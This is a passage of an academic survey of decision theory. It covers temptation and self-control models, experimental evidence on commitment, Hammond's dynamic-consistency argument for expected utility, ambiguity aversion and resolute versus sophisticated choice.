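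A person who feels no temptation judges a menu by its best item, so adding a worse item makes no difference to her. Gul and Pesendorfer replace this rule with a weaker one, called set betweenness. Let *A ∪ B* be the menu that contains everything on *A* and everything on *B*, and let ≽ mean "is at least as good as". Then:

*A* ≽ *B* implies *A* ≽ *A ∪ B* ≽ *B*

If a woman prefers a menu with only salad to a menu with only a burger, the axiom leaves three possibilities for the menu with both:

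- It is as good as salad alone. The burger does not tempt her.
- It is worse than salad alone but better than the burger alone. The burger tempts her, and she resists.
- It is only as good as the burger alone. The burger tempts her, and she gives in.

The axiom assumes that an option she does not choose can never make her better off, and that only the most tempting option on the menu affects her. Both assumptions are open to doubt. Temptations might add up, for example, so that a menu with salad, a burger and cake is worse than one with salad and just one of the other two. Gul and Pesendorfer mention this case but exclude it to keep their theory close to the standard one. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009) argue in *Temptation-Driven Preferences* that the axiom is too restrictive.

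The other three axioms are familiar from expected utility theory. The ranking of menus must be complete and transitive, continuous, and satisfy the independence axiom, so that mixing two menus with the same third menu leaves their ranking unchanged. Independence requires slightly more here than usual, because if chance decides which of two menus she gets, she must not mind whether she finds out before or after making her choices.

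Gul and Pesendorfer prove that a ranking of menus satisfies all four axioms exactly when this formula represents it, for some continuous and linear *u* and *v*:

*U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)*, with *x* and *y* in *A*

The function *u* gives the value of an item when it is the only one on the menu, because *v* then cancels out. *v* measures how tempting an item is. At lunchtime she chooses the item *x* with the highest *u + v*, a compromise between what she values and what tempts her. The second maximum is *v(y)*, where *y* is the most tempting item. The menu is therefore worth *u(x)* minus the cost of self-control, *v(y) − v(x)*, which is zero if she eats the most tempting item.

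The formula satisfies set betweenness. Suppose menu *A* is at least as good as menu *B*. Let *p* be the highest *u + v* on a menu and *q* the highest *v*, so that the menu is worth *p − q*. The combined menu is then worth the larger *p* minus the larger *q*. If both come from the same menu, the combined menu is worth as much as that one. If the larger *p* comes from *A* and the larger *q* from *B*, the combined menu is worth no more than *A*, which has the same *p* and a smaller or equal *q*, and no less than *B*, which has the same *q* and a smaller or equal *p*. If the larger *p* comes from *B* and the larger *q* from *A*, the same reasoning shows that the combined menu is worth no more than *B* and no less than *A*. Since *A* is at least as good as *B*, all three are equal in this case.

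Suppose the salad has *u* = 5 and *v* = 0, and the burger has *u* = 2. The table shows what each menu is worth when the burger's *v* is 2 and when it is 4.

| Menu | She eats (*v* = 2) | Value | She eats (*v* = 4) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad only | salad | 5 | salad | 5 |
| Both | salad | 5 − 2 = 3 | burger | 6 − 4 = 2 |
| Burger only | burger | 4 − 2 = 2 | burger | 6 − 4 = 2 |

When the burger's *v* is 2, its total of 4 is less than the salad's 5, so she eats the salad, and resisting the burger lowers her utility by 2. When its *v* is 4, its total of 6 is higher, so she gives in. She then uses no self-control, but her lunch has a *u* of 2 instead of 5. She switches at a *v* of 3, the difference between the two items in *u*. Raising the burger's *v* makes the menu with both items steadily worse up to that point, but has no further effect beyond it, because she eats the burger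 anyway.

### Is she really consistent?

Gul and Pesendorfer rank each item together with the menu it came from. When the burger's *v* is 4, eating salad with the burger available is worth 5 − 4 = 1 to the woman, and eating the burger is worth 2. Her ranking is the same in the morning as at lunchtime, so if both will be available, she already plans to have the burger. When she gives in, she is therefore following her plan, even though she seems to have abandoned a plan to eat salad. She would prefer salad from a menu without a burger to either of these lunches.

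The same reasoning explains the preference reversals in discounting experiments. Someone who chooses in advance between $100 on day 30 and $110 on day 31 is choosing between two menus with one item each, so only *u* matters. If she chooses on day 30 instead, both payments are on one menu and the immediate one tempts her, so she maximises *u + v*. Gul and Pesendorfer (2002), in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, say that in finite problems their model covers all the behaviour that time-inconsistent models generate, and also allows for self-control.

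Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that they use an idea from Mark Machina, who observed in 1989 that redefining preferences over a larger space can remove inconsistencies in choices under risk. Their theory restricts how a person can rank menus, because *u* and *v* must stay the same from one menu to the next. Without this requirement the theory would be empty, since a rich enough description of the options might remove any inconsistency.

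Those restrictions do not help when self-control is so hard that a person always gives in. Gul and Pesendorfer show that she then behaves exactly like a Strotz consumer who foresees his own choices. The two accounts differ only in how they judge her welfare. Taking the burger off the menu makes her better off if she has a single preference over menus, but if her morning and lunchtime selves have different preferences, it helps the morning self and may harm the lunchtime self.

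The theory also assumes that she predicts her lunchtime choice correctly. If she expects to eat the salad and then orders the burger, she has departed from her plan, however her options are described.

### One preference or several selves

Thomas Schelling, writing about self-management in the 1970s, described the dieter as having two selves who are in charge at different times, one who wants to lose weight and one who wants to eat. Ainslie describes self-control as bargaining between a person's present and future selves. On both views, someone who locks away the biscuits is acting against a later self with different preferences.

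In dual-self models, both selves exist at the same moment. In the standard version, a short-run self cares only about the current period, and a long-run self can overrule it by giving up some utility. In the lunch example, the long-run self would give up 2 units of utility to have the salad. Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *A Dual-Self Model of Impulse Control*, show that their basic model is consistent with Gul and Pesendorfer's axioms. So the number of selves is to some extent a matter of description, since two selves in conflict and one person who dislikes temptation can rank menus in the same way.

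The models make different predictions when the person is also doing a demanding mental task. Experiments have found that people resist temptation less well during such a task, and Fudenberg and Levine argue that the axioms must be relaxed to allow for this. If the task doubled the cost of refusing the burger from 2 to 4, resisting would leave the woman with 1 and giving in would leave her with 2, so she would eat the burger. A fixed *u* and *v* cannot produce that change, because neither the lunch nor the menu is different.

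If the short-run self in a dual-self model cares only about the current period, ordering lunch one period before eating it involves no temptation, whether a period lasts a minute or a day. The prediction therefore depends on how the theorist divides up time. *Timing and Self-Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2012) shows that this problem goes away if the short-run self is not completely short-sighted. The paper also adds a variable for mental resources, so that the cost of self-control depends on how much of it the person has recently used.

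### Paying to remove an option one would not choose

A beta-delta discounter who knows what she will do would give up something to remove an option only if she would otherwise choose it. By contrast, the woman in Gul and Pesendorfer's model would give up as much as 2 to have the burger taken off the menu when its *v* is 2, even though she would eat the salad either way. Likewise, if tastes change, an asset that is hard to sell is worth extra only to someone who would otherwise have spent the money. If temptation is itself unpleasant, the asset may also be worth extra to someone who would have left the money alone.

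Paying to remove the burger does not prove that someone exerts self-control, though. Suppose another woman finds the burger easy to resist on some days and impossible on others, and expects to give in two times out of three. The menu with both options is worth (1/3 × 5) + (2/3 × 2) = 3 to her, as in the example, although she never exerts self-control. *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices* (Toussaert, 2018) cites Dekel and Lipman's proof that any ranking of menus that fits Gul and Pesendorfer's formula also fits a model of someone who has no self-control and is unsure what will tempt her. Investigators therefore need to know how people rank menus, what they expect to choose, and what they actually choose.

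*Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) reports a field study in which a rural bank in the Philippines offered 710 randomly chosen clients a savings account that they could not draw on until they reached a date or an amount they had set themselves. The account paid the same 4 per cent interest as an ordinary one, so its only advantage was the restriction. Of these clients, 202 opened one. Women who had given present-biased answers to hypothetical questions were more likely to do so. After a year, average savings among everyone offered the account, including those who declined, had risen by 81 percentage points relative to a control group, or 411 pesos (about $8).

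The account evidently changed what people did with their money, as one would expect if some of them would otherwise have spent it. But a client who always managed to save, and found it a struggle, would also have opened the account. Ashraf and colleagues accept this and say their results support temptation models, hyperbolic discounting, or both.

People can also sign up for commitments that are bad for them. *When Commitment Fails* reports a later field experiment in which low-income clients chose their own instalment savings plans and their own penalties for missing payments. Average savings rose considerably, but 55 per cent of the clients defaulted and lost money.

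### How much of the demand for commitment is noise

Some people may accept a commitment because they misjudge what it is worth. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, tested this with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Members chose between $80 with no conditions and $80 paid only if they went at least 8, 12 or 16 times in the next four weeks. The conditional payment was never larger, so the obvious reason to choose it was to push oneself to go to the gym. When the target was 8 visits, 64 per cent of members chose it, compared with 49 per cent for 12 visits and 32 per cent for 16.

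The researchers also offered members $80 on condition that they went to the gym *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27 and 34 per cent accepted. A person who struggles to exercise has no reason to want a penalty for exercising, yet Carrera and colleagues report in a later version of the paper that about half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less. They checked whether members had confused the two offers or stopped paying attention, and ruled out both.

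Members did want to change their behaviour, according to a separate measure. Someone who expects to go eight times should value an extra dollar per visit at about $8 if she cares only about the money. If she values it at more, she must also want the incentive to go more often. On average, members valued getting themselves to the gym at between $1.78 and $3.00 per visit, but those who valued this more were no more likely to accept a contract. When the researchers told some members how often they had gone in the past and that people at this gym tended to overestimate their attendance, their measured desire for an incentive rose, but fewer accepted the contracts to go more often. This makes sense if those members now saw a greater risk of losing the $80. Using a fitted beta-delta model, Carrera and colleagues estimate that people who took the contracts lost the equivalent of $8 to $19 on average.

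Accepting a free or cheap commitment is weak evidence of temptation. In Augenblick and colleagues' experiment on rescheduling work, 59 per cent of people chose commitment when it was free, but almost nobody did when it cost $0.25.

Toussaert's experiment is a better test because she recorded rankings, expectations and behaviour for the same people. For 45 minutes, 120 participants at New York University watched a number that changed every second. Prompts to report the number appeared at five random times, and each correct report earned $2. As a temptation, participants could give up payment for one prompt to read a strange true story written by someone in the room. They ranked three menus: no access to the story, certain access at the cost of one payment, and the freedom to decide during the task. A lottery then assigned each participant a menu, favouring the ones they had ranked higher.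 At least half the participants got the free choice regardless of their ranking, so Toussaert could observe people who had the choice but would have preferred not to.

Forty-three participants, or 36 per cent, ranked no access first, free choice second and certain access last, as would someone who expects to resist temptation with effort. Only three gave the ranking of someone who knows she will give in, which puts free choice no higher than certain access. Of the 43, only one predicted that a person with the same ranking would read the story. Twenty-seven of the 43 had the free choice, and only one of them read the story, compared with a quarter of the other participants who had the choice.

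Uncertainty about giving in does not explain these rankings well. If it did, people who thought themselves more likely to read the story would have offered more to remove it, but they offered $0.13 on average, compared with $0.15 from those who thought it very unlikely. Interest in the story made more difference, with curious people offering $0.20 and the others $0.07. There was also some evidence that resisting took effort. Of those who could read the story at any time, 32 per cent answered every prompt correctly, compared with 52 per cent of those who could not read it. The gap was only marginally significant once Toussaert controlled for how people had ranked the menus.

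Noise probably accounts for some of the 43 apparent self-control types. A participant with no interest in the story should be indifferent between no access and free choice, and if she broke the tie at random, she would rank free choice first as often as second. Twenty-five people ranked free choice first, no access second and certain access last, so the 43 are more than random tie-breaking would produce, but not overwhelmingly more. When Toussaert counted a preference as strict only if the person would give up money or work extra minutes for it, the 43 fell to 28 and the 25 to 13.

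The rankings are also evidence against set betweenness as a general rule. The axiom rules out ranking the free choice above both of the other menus, as 41 participants did, or below both, as eight did. Even on the stricter count, 30 of the 120 participants violated it in one of these ways, most of them because they wanted to keep their options open.

The setting may have made the story unusually easy to resist. Everything happened within two hours, the story was the only distraction, and participants knew exactly what they would lose by reading it. The gym members had to fit their visits into four weeks of ordinary life, and on average they overestimated how often they would go.

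## The case that consistency under uncertainty requires expected utility

Even when neither delay nor temptation is involved, a person may abandon a plan simply because a chance event has turned out in one of the ways she had allowed for. Someone who follows expected utility theory avoids this problem, provided she revises her probabilities correctly as she learns. She gives each outcome a utility, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, adds up the results for each option and chooses the option with the highest total. The economist Peter Hammond argued that this is the only way of choosing that avoids the problem. His critics mostly accept the proof but reject one of its assumptions.

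### The common-ratio case

A game has two stages. In the first, there is a 75 per cent chance that the game ends and you win nothing. Otherwise, you choose between 3,000 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. Before the game starts, a plan to take the certain sum gives you a 25 per cent chance of 3,000, and a plan to gamble gives you a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 (0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2).

In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) asked people about these prospects in separate one-stage questions. Offered 3,000 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, 80 per cent of respondents chose the certain sum. Offered a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 or a 20 per cent chance of 4,000, 65 per cent chose the chance of 4,000. This is called the common-ratio effect because the second question divides both chances of winning by the same number.

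No set of utilities fits both answers. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first answer means that *u*(3,000) is greater than 0.8 × *u*(4,000). Multiplying both sides by 0.25 shows that 0.25 × *u*(3,000) is greater than 0.2 × *u*(4,000), which contradicts the second answer. The answers also violate the independence axiom, because each option in the second question is a 25 per cent chance of the matching option in the first and a 75 per cent chance of nothing.

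Tversky and Kahneman proposed in 1992 that people do not use probabilities as they stand. They weight them by a curve that exaggerates small chances and shrinks large ones:

*w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)*, with *γ* = 0.61 for gains

Suppose a woman weights probabilities this way and values money in proportion to its amount. The table shows what her two plans are worth to her before the first stage and after she has survived it.

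| Judged | Gamble on 4,000 | Take 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first stage | 0.261 × 4,000 ≈ 1,043 | 0.291 × 3,000 ≈ 872 |
| At the choice | 0.607 × 4,000 ≈ 2,430 | 3,000 |

She plans to gamble, but when she reaches the choice she takes the 3,000. She always knew that she might reach it, so her preferences are dynamically inconsistent. Cutting a chance of winning from 25 to 20 per cent reduces the weight she gives it by only about a tenth, but cutting certainty to 80 per cent reduces the weight by nearly 40 per cent. She would abandon her plan in the same way for any certain sum between about 2,430 and 3,590.

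### Hammond's theorem

Hammond worked on changing tastes and consistent choice in a paper of 1976, and Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, applied the approach to uncertainty. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, gives a shorter version. He starts from behaviour and derives the preferences. For every choice point in every decision tree, a "behaviour norm" specifies which actions are acceptable, and there must always be at least one. He makes three assumptions about it:

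- Unrestricted domain: the norm covers every finite decision tree that one could construct from the given outcomes.
- Consistency: an action is acceptable at a choice point in a large tree exactly when it would be acceptable if the tree began at that point.
- Consequentialism: if two trees make the same prospects available, acceptable behaviour leads to the same prospects in both, whatever the shape of the trees.

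The proof of independence needs only a two-stage tree. Take any prospects *p*, *q* and *r*, and any probability *m* above zero.

1. In the first tree, the agent simply chooses between *p* and *q*. Suppose it chooses *p*.
2. The second tree begins with a chance point. With probability *m*, the agent reaches the same choice between *p* and *q*, and otherwise it gets *r*. By consistency, it still chooses *p*.
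3. Seen from the start of the second tree, the agent has ended up with the mixture *mp + (1 − m)r*, when it could have had *mq + (1 − m)r*.
4. In the third tree, the agent chooses between these two mixtures directly. The available prospects are the same as in the second tree, so by consequentialism it chooses the mixture containing *p*.

If both *p* and *q* are acceptable in the first tree, then by the same steps both mixtures are acceptable in the third. The agent therefore ranks the mixtures as it ranks *p* and *q*, which is the independence axiom. In the common-ratio case, *p* is the certain 3,000, *q* is the gamble, *r* is winning nothing and *m* is 0.25.

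Hammond also derives a complete and transitive ranking, although an agent with incomplete preferences can find two options acceptable without ranking them. The ranking need not have a utility function. For example, someone might always pick the lower chance of dying, however small the difference, and use her chance of a prize only to break ties. She satisfies all three assumptions, but no finite utilities can represent her choices. Hammond rules out such choices and derives expected utility by adding a fourth assumption, continuity, under which small changes in probability cannot suddenly make an acceptable action unacceptable.

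In the proof, consistency applies to what the agent does, whatever it may have planned. Hammond calls this condition almost tautological, because an agent that has reached a choice point faces only the rest of the tree. The woman in the common-ratio case satisfies it, since she takes the 3,000 whether or not there was a first stage. But she violates consequentialism, because she would pick a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 if she had to choose before the game, yet in the two-stage game she ends up with a 25 per cent chance of 3,000.

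The objections are easier to follow if the argument is instead divided into three assumptions. The first is that the agent's choice at each point depends only on what can still happen. The second is that the agent carries out the plan that looked best at the outset. The third is that it cares only about final outcomes and their probabilities. Together these assumptions imply independence, so anyone who wants to keep common-ratio preferences has to give up at least one of them.

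In *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, Hammond (2022) restates the theorem in terms of mistakes that an agent could have foreseen. He borrows an example from Leonard Savage, in which a man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio for $93.85 because the difference seems trivial, though he would never spend that much on a radio if he already had the car. Hammond proves that an agent can avoid such regrets in every decision tree only if its ranking is complete and transitive, and satisfies both independence and a matching condition for events whose probabilities are unknown. But regret, as he defines it, depends only on the remaining options and what the agent knows about the state of the world, so this definition already excludes someone who judges her options by the risks she has run.

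### Risks already borne

*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) defends such a person. The woman in the two-stage game ran a 75 per cent risk of winning nothing. In a passage quoted in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice* (Gul and Lantto, 1990), Machina describes such a risk as gone "in the sense of having been consumed", which does not make it irrelevant. Similarly, Schwarz's wine drinker takes account of the glass he had yesterday.

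On Machina's view, when the woman reaches the choice, she should still compare a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 with a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. She values these at 1,043 and 872, so she gambles, as she planned. If someone offered her the same choice without the first stage, she would take the 3,000. She carries out her plans and cares only about outcomes and their probabilities, but her choice now depends partly on what could have happened earlier but didn't. A resolute agent would also gamble but, unlike Machina's agent, might be acting against its present preference.

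Machina's best-known example is about a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either outright. This violates independence, which implies that a mixture of two equally good options is just as good as either one. If Abigail wins the toss, the mother gives her the treat, because Benjamin has had his chance. If the mother considered only her remaining options, she would again prefer a toss to giving Abigail the treat, and she would keep tossing.

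Few people would call the mother irrational, but her example may not be a hard test of independence. Hammond answers it by describing the outcomes more fully. "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Abigail gets the treat because her mother chose her", and once the two are separated, the mother's preferences can satisfy independence. He accepts that consequentialism becomes a tautology if the descriptions include everything relevant, and he would rather argue about what they should include.

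This answer limits what the theorem can rule out. If "3,000 after surviving a 75 per cent risk" is also an outcome of its own, the woman's choice in the two-stage game has no bearing on her choice between ordinary sums of money, and the theorem no longer rules out her preferences. The unrestricted domain also becomes hard to make sense of, because it would have to include trees where Abigail is certain to get the treat after a fair toss. So the theorem rules out common-ratio preferences only for someone who agrees that past risks should not count as part of the outcome. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, point out that the same dispute arises over risk, unknown probabilities and fairness. Counting past risks seems to me easiest to defend in cases about fairness and hardest in cases about money.

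Machina's view also has practical drawbacks. To decide what to do, the agent must remember the risks that did not materialise, and it is unclear how far back it should go. It also cannot solve a decision tree by starting with the last choices and working backwards, because the best last choice depends on the rest of the tree.

Gul and Lantto look for a middle position, and suggest that perhaps an unrealised risk should matter only if it changed what the agent could get. If the best prospect available at the start is still available, and nothing new has been added, the agent has no reason for disappointment or elation and should still be willing to choose it. They illustrate a related condition with a commuter who has two equally good plans. One is to drive if it rains and cycle if it's sunny, and the other is to take the bus if it rains and walk if it's sunny. Driving if it rains and walking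 if it's sunny should then be just as good.

For agents that act on a single, continuous ranking of prospects and prefer better odds, each of these conditions holds exactly when the ranking satisfies "betweenness", which means that someone indifferent between two prospects is also indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two. Betweenness is weaker than independence and allows many choices that violate expected utility theory, but the mother violates it, and so does the woman with the 1992 weighting curve. She values a certain 2,430 and an 80 per cent chance of 4,000 equally, but by Tversky and Kahneman's formula she values a coin toss between them at only about 2,310.

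Whether a violation of independence is irrational also depends on what the agent wants. Critics of such violations argue that people who commit them do badly by their own standards, and Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses sequences of trades to defend independence and the other axioms. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) replies that if a person's attitude to risk is part of what she values, and not just a means to good outcomes, a sequence of choices that looks bad judged only by its outcomes does not show that she was irrational.

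### Planning around the change of mind

A person may also accept that her preferences will change and plan accordingly. If the woman is sophisticated in this sense, she knows before the first stage that she will take the 3,000, so she values the game at 872. She would accept 900 not to play, although the game would be worth 1,043 to her if she could commit to gambling. Karni and Safra developed this approach in 1989 and 1990 for people who depart from expected utility.

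Economists usually describe sophisticated choice as a game between a person's successive selves. Siniscalchi's *Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (2011) instead uses only the person's ranking of decision trees at the outset, much as Gul and Pesendorfer used rankings of menus. Suppose she would rather be bound to gamble than bound to take the 3,000, but values having both options no more than being bound to take the 3,000. She evidently expects to take the 3,000 when she has the choice. If we assume her prediction is correct, her preferences among trees can therefore reveal both her later preference and the fact that she foresees it.

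Sophistication gives definite predictions, but it drops the assumption that the agent carries out the plan that looks best at the outset. This can harm the agent more than missing a gamble would. When probabilities are unknown, a sophisticated agent can even choose a plan that pays less than another available plan whatever happens.

### Which assumption people break

Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, investigated where ordinary choices depart from the argument. They turned the common-ratio problem into a series of versions, each one step different from the last, and gave different versions to different people. In one version, people chose before the first-stage risk was resolved, and in another, they chose only after surviving it. Choices differed significantly between these two versions, which suggests that people do not carry out the plans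 they would have made. This counts against Machina's account as a description of behaviour.

In Kahneman and Tversky's earlier version of the two-stage game, by contrast, people had to choose before the first stage, and 78 per cent chose the 3,000. They seem to have ignored the first stage because it was common to both options. These people would have had no reason to change their choice at the second stage. But they treated a 25 per cent chance of reaching a certain 3,000 differently from a plain 25 per cent chance of 3,000, so they cared about more than final outcomes and their probabilities. The question was hypothetical, and whether people combine the two stages may depend on small changes in how experimenters present them.

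Unlike the two experiments above, *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, by Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, compares each person's plan with what that person later does. It uses brokerage records as well as experiments. People plan to keep taking risks after gains and to stop after losses, but in practice they stop early after gains and keep taking risks after losses. More people accept a risk when they can commit to their original strategy, so at least some of them seem to expect that they would otherwise abandon it.

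This is strong evidence that people break plans about risk outside the common-ratio problem. It is less clear that they do so because they violate independence. A loss changes how much money a person has and may change what she counts as breaking even, whereas surviving the first stage of the common-ratio game changes only the odds. Past risks do seem to affect these investors, though by leading them away from their plans.

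### When the probabilities are unknown

Hammond's 2022 theorem also excludes the preferences that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. Siniscalchi uses a version with 90 balls in an urn. Thirty are amber, and the other 60 are blue or green in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on amber than on blue, but would rather bet on "blue or green" than on "amber or green". If they had a single probability for each colour, the first choice would mean that amber was more likely than blue, and the second would mean that amber was less likely than blue.

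A common explanation is that people consider a set of probabilities and judge each bet by the worst of them. Here, the probability of amber is 1/3 and that of blue is anything from 0 to 2/3. The worst-case chance of winning is then 1/3 for amber and 0 for blue, but 1/3 for "amber or green" and 2/3 for "blue or green".

Suppose a woman who thinks this way can place a bet that pays 1 if the ball is green. If it isn't green, she is told so and then chooses between a bet on amber and a bet on blue. In advance, she wants to choose blue, because the plan then wins on blue or green. But once she knows the ball isn't green, the probability of amber is between 1/3 and 1, and the probability of blue is between 0 and 2/3. In the worst case, the bet on amber is worth 1/3 and the bet on blue is worth 0, so she bets on amber.

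If she foresees this, the bet is worth only 1/3 to her. Siniscalchi lets her choose a safer option that pays 1 on green and 1/2 on any other colour. She takes it because it is worth 1/2, although she would have preferred the bet if she could have committed to blue. She would also turn down free information about whether the ball was green if doing so meant choosing her colour at once. Siniscalchi regards this as a reasonable way to limit her later options.

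Jaffray's *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (1998) gives a more troubling example, with red, black and yellow balls in place of amber, blue and green. A man can wait for a coin toss before betting. If it lands heads, he can take a bet that pays $100 if a red ball is drawn, or one that pays $100 if a black ball is drawn, plus a small bonus, say $2, whether he wins or loses. If it lands tails, he has the same options with yellow in place of black. He dislikes unknown probabilities, so he knows that he will choose red either way, a bet worth $33.33 to him.

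He can also take a bet before the toss that pays $100 for heads and black or tails and yellow, plus a $1 bonus, win or lose. The coin makes his chance of winning exactly 1/3, however many balls are black, so the bet is worth $34.33 and he accepts it. But if he had waited and then bet on black after heads and yellow after tails, he would have won in the same cases and received a $2 bonus instead of $1, so his foresight costs him a dollar for certain. This is harder to excuse than avoiding information, because he only had to trust himself to follow a plan that was better in every case.

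Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, identify a condition, called rectangularity, under which people who judge by the worst case have no such reversals. Each probability distribution in the set can be split into what it implies about the next piece of information and what it implies after that information arrives. The set is rectangular if combining the first part of any distribution with the second part of any other always gives a distribution in the set. The worst case for the whole tree is then made up of the worst cases at each stage, so an agent can work backwards without changing its mind.

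The set in the urn example is not rectangular. It includes a distribution with no green balls and another with no blue balls, but not the combination in which the ball is certain not to be green and certain to be amber if it is not green. The table shows each bet's value before the draw when the set includes the missing combinations.

| Bet pays 1 on | Original set | Rectangular set |
|---|---|---|
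| Amber | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| Blue | 0 | 0 |
| Amber or green | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Blue or green | 2/3 | 0 |

The woman now prefers amber to blue both before and after she learns that the ball isn't green, so she is consistent. But she values a bet on "blue or green" at nothing, although 60 of the 90 balls are blue or green. She also no longer shows the pattern of choices that the theory was meant to explain. Epstein and Schneider reply that the set helps describe her preferences and need not match the urn compositions she thinks possible. Whether a set is rectangular also depends on the order in which information arrives, so a set that is rectangular when she first learns whether the ball is green may not be when she first learns whether it is blue.

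Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that such consequences count against treating Ellsberg's choices as rational. A sophisticated agent may avoid free information, and an agent that keeps its plans by taking account of options no longer available behaves like someone who cannot ignore sunk costs. They also object to calling the sets of probabilities "beliefs" if there is no satisfactory way to revise them on new evidence. In their view, people distrust unknown odds because in ordinary life someone may have rigged them, and carry this habit into experiments where nobody has. That would explain the choices without changing the theory of rational choice, but it does not by itself show that a person with no idea of the proportions ought to settle on one probability.

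### Caring when uncertainty resolves

An agent can also keep its plans by giving up the assumption that only final outcomes and their probabilities matter. The woman in the common-ratio case could evaluate the last choice first. There she values the gamble at 2,430, so she prefers the 3,000. She then multiplies each value by 0.291, the weight she gives to a 25 per cent chance, and gets 872 for the 3,000 and about 706 for the gamble. She plans to take the 3,000 and does so. But she then values a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 at 1,043 if it is resolved in one stage and at about 706 if it is resolved in two.

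Kreps and Porteus (1978) built a theory of choice over time on this idea, and Epstein and Zin (1989) developed a version that economists use to study saving and asset prices. The agent gives each point in the tree a value, which depends on what it consumes now and on the values it may reach next:

*Vₜ = [(1 − δ) × cₜ^ρ + δ × (E[Vₜ₊₁^α])^(ρ/α)]^(1/ρ)*

Here *cₜ* is consumption at date *t*, *δ* is the weight on the future and E is the expected value. The parameter *ρ* measures how willing the agent is to shift consumption between dates, and *α* measures how willing it is to take risks. Ordinary discounted expected utility requires the two parameters to be equal, so an agent that dislikes risk must dislike uneven consumption over time to the same degree.

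Suppose a man consumes nothing this year and 16 next year, and a coin toss decides whether he consumes 0 or 20 the year after. Let *ρ* be 1 and *α* be 1/2, and leave out the weights *δ* and 1 − *δ* to keep the numbers simple. He then values an uncertain prospect by averaging the square roots of its possible values and squaring the average.

If he learns the result of the toss next year, his value then is either 16 + 0 = 16 or 16 + 20 = 36. The average of their square roots is 5, so the prospect is worth 25 to him today. If he learns it only in the final year, the uncertain consumption is worth (√20 / 2)² = 5 next year. His value next year is then certain to be 16 + 5 = 21, so the prospect is worth 21 today. He prefers to know early, even though his consumption and its probabilities are the same in both cases and he can't do anything with the information. He would prefer to know late if *α*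 were greater than *ρ*, and would not care if they were equal.

His preferences are still time-consistent. When he plans, he values next year's options as he will value them then, and raising any of those values raises the value of the whole plan. The option that will look best later is therefore always part of the best plan now. In Kreps and Porteus's theory, the agent also satisfies the independence axiom when comparing prospects whose uncertainty resolves at the same date. The agent departs from Hammond's assumptions only by distinguishing between trees that offer the same outcomes with the same probabilities but resolve the uncertainty at different speeds.

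Economists who want to vary *ρ* and *α* separately may see this interest in early or late news as an unwanted side effect. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026), in *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk*, note that the standard models cannot avoid it in general choice problems. A model can separate attitudes to time from attitudes to risk and keep choices consistent only if the agent sometimes cares when it learns the outcome.

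## Keeping to the original plan: resolute and updateless choice

A resolute woman in the common-ratio game gambles because she planned to, even though she would now rather take the 3,000. Like Machina's agent, she avoids Hammond's conclusion by denying that her choice should depend only on what can still happen.

### Cooperation between successive selves

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He treats a person's successive selves as partners who can each do better by cooperating than by acting alone.

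The cinema problem shows how this can work. The sophisticated agent sees the mediocre film and the resolute agent sees the best one, which are worth 3 and 6.5 on the first Saturday. On later Saturdays the mediocre film is in the past and is worth nothing, while the best film is worth 6.5 or, on the last Saturday, 13. So on all four Saturdays the agent would rather have been resolute than sophisticated. On the third Saturday it would prefer the great film to the best one, but an agent that gave in to that preference would have foreseen this and gone to the mediocre film on the first Saturday.

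A resolute person can also avoid paying for outside help to keep to a plan. Suppose someone offers to hold the woman in the common-ratio game to her gamble in return for 100 of her winnings. The table uses the same probability weights as before.

| What happens | Value before the first stage | Value at the choice |
|---|---|---|
| She gambles unaided | 1,043 | 2,430 |
| She pays to be held to the gamble | 1,017 | 2,369 |
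| She takes the 3,000 | 872 | 3,000 |

A sophisticated woman accepts the offer because 1,017 is more than 872, but a resolute woman gambles and keeps the 100, which is better by her own standards at both times.

The argument is weaker without the offer, because the sophisticated woman then takes the 3,000, which she prefers to the gamble by the time she chooses. Resolve would benefit her earlier self at her later self's expense. McClennen's argument is therefore strongest where all the selves would be worse off if they didn't trust one another. It gives the later self little reason to cooperate where she would get what she prefers without cooperating.

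In *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, Hey and Lotito used people's decisions and their valuations of decision problems to infer whether each person was naive, resolute or sophisticated. Most were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive, and very few were sophisticated. The experiment suggests that sticking to the plan is more common than planning around reversals one foresees, which is what economists often assume people do.

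### Avoiding dominated plans

Jaffray sees two problems with committing to the best complete plan at the start. Even a medium-sized decision tree may contain too many plans to compare, and later selves may refuse to carry out a plan they dislike. He therefore looks for forms of cooperation that require less of the later selves.

His main aim is to avoid dominated plans. One plan dominates another if it pays at least as much whatever happens, and more in at least one case. In the example with the coin and the coloured balls, the sophisticated man's early bet is dominated, because waiting could have earned him a dollar more in every case.

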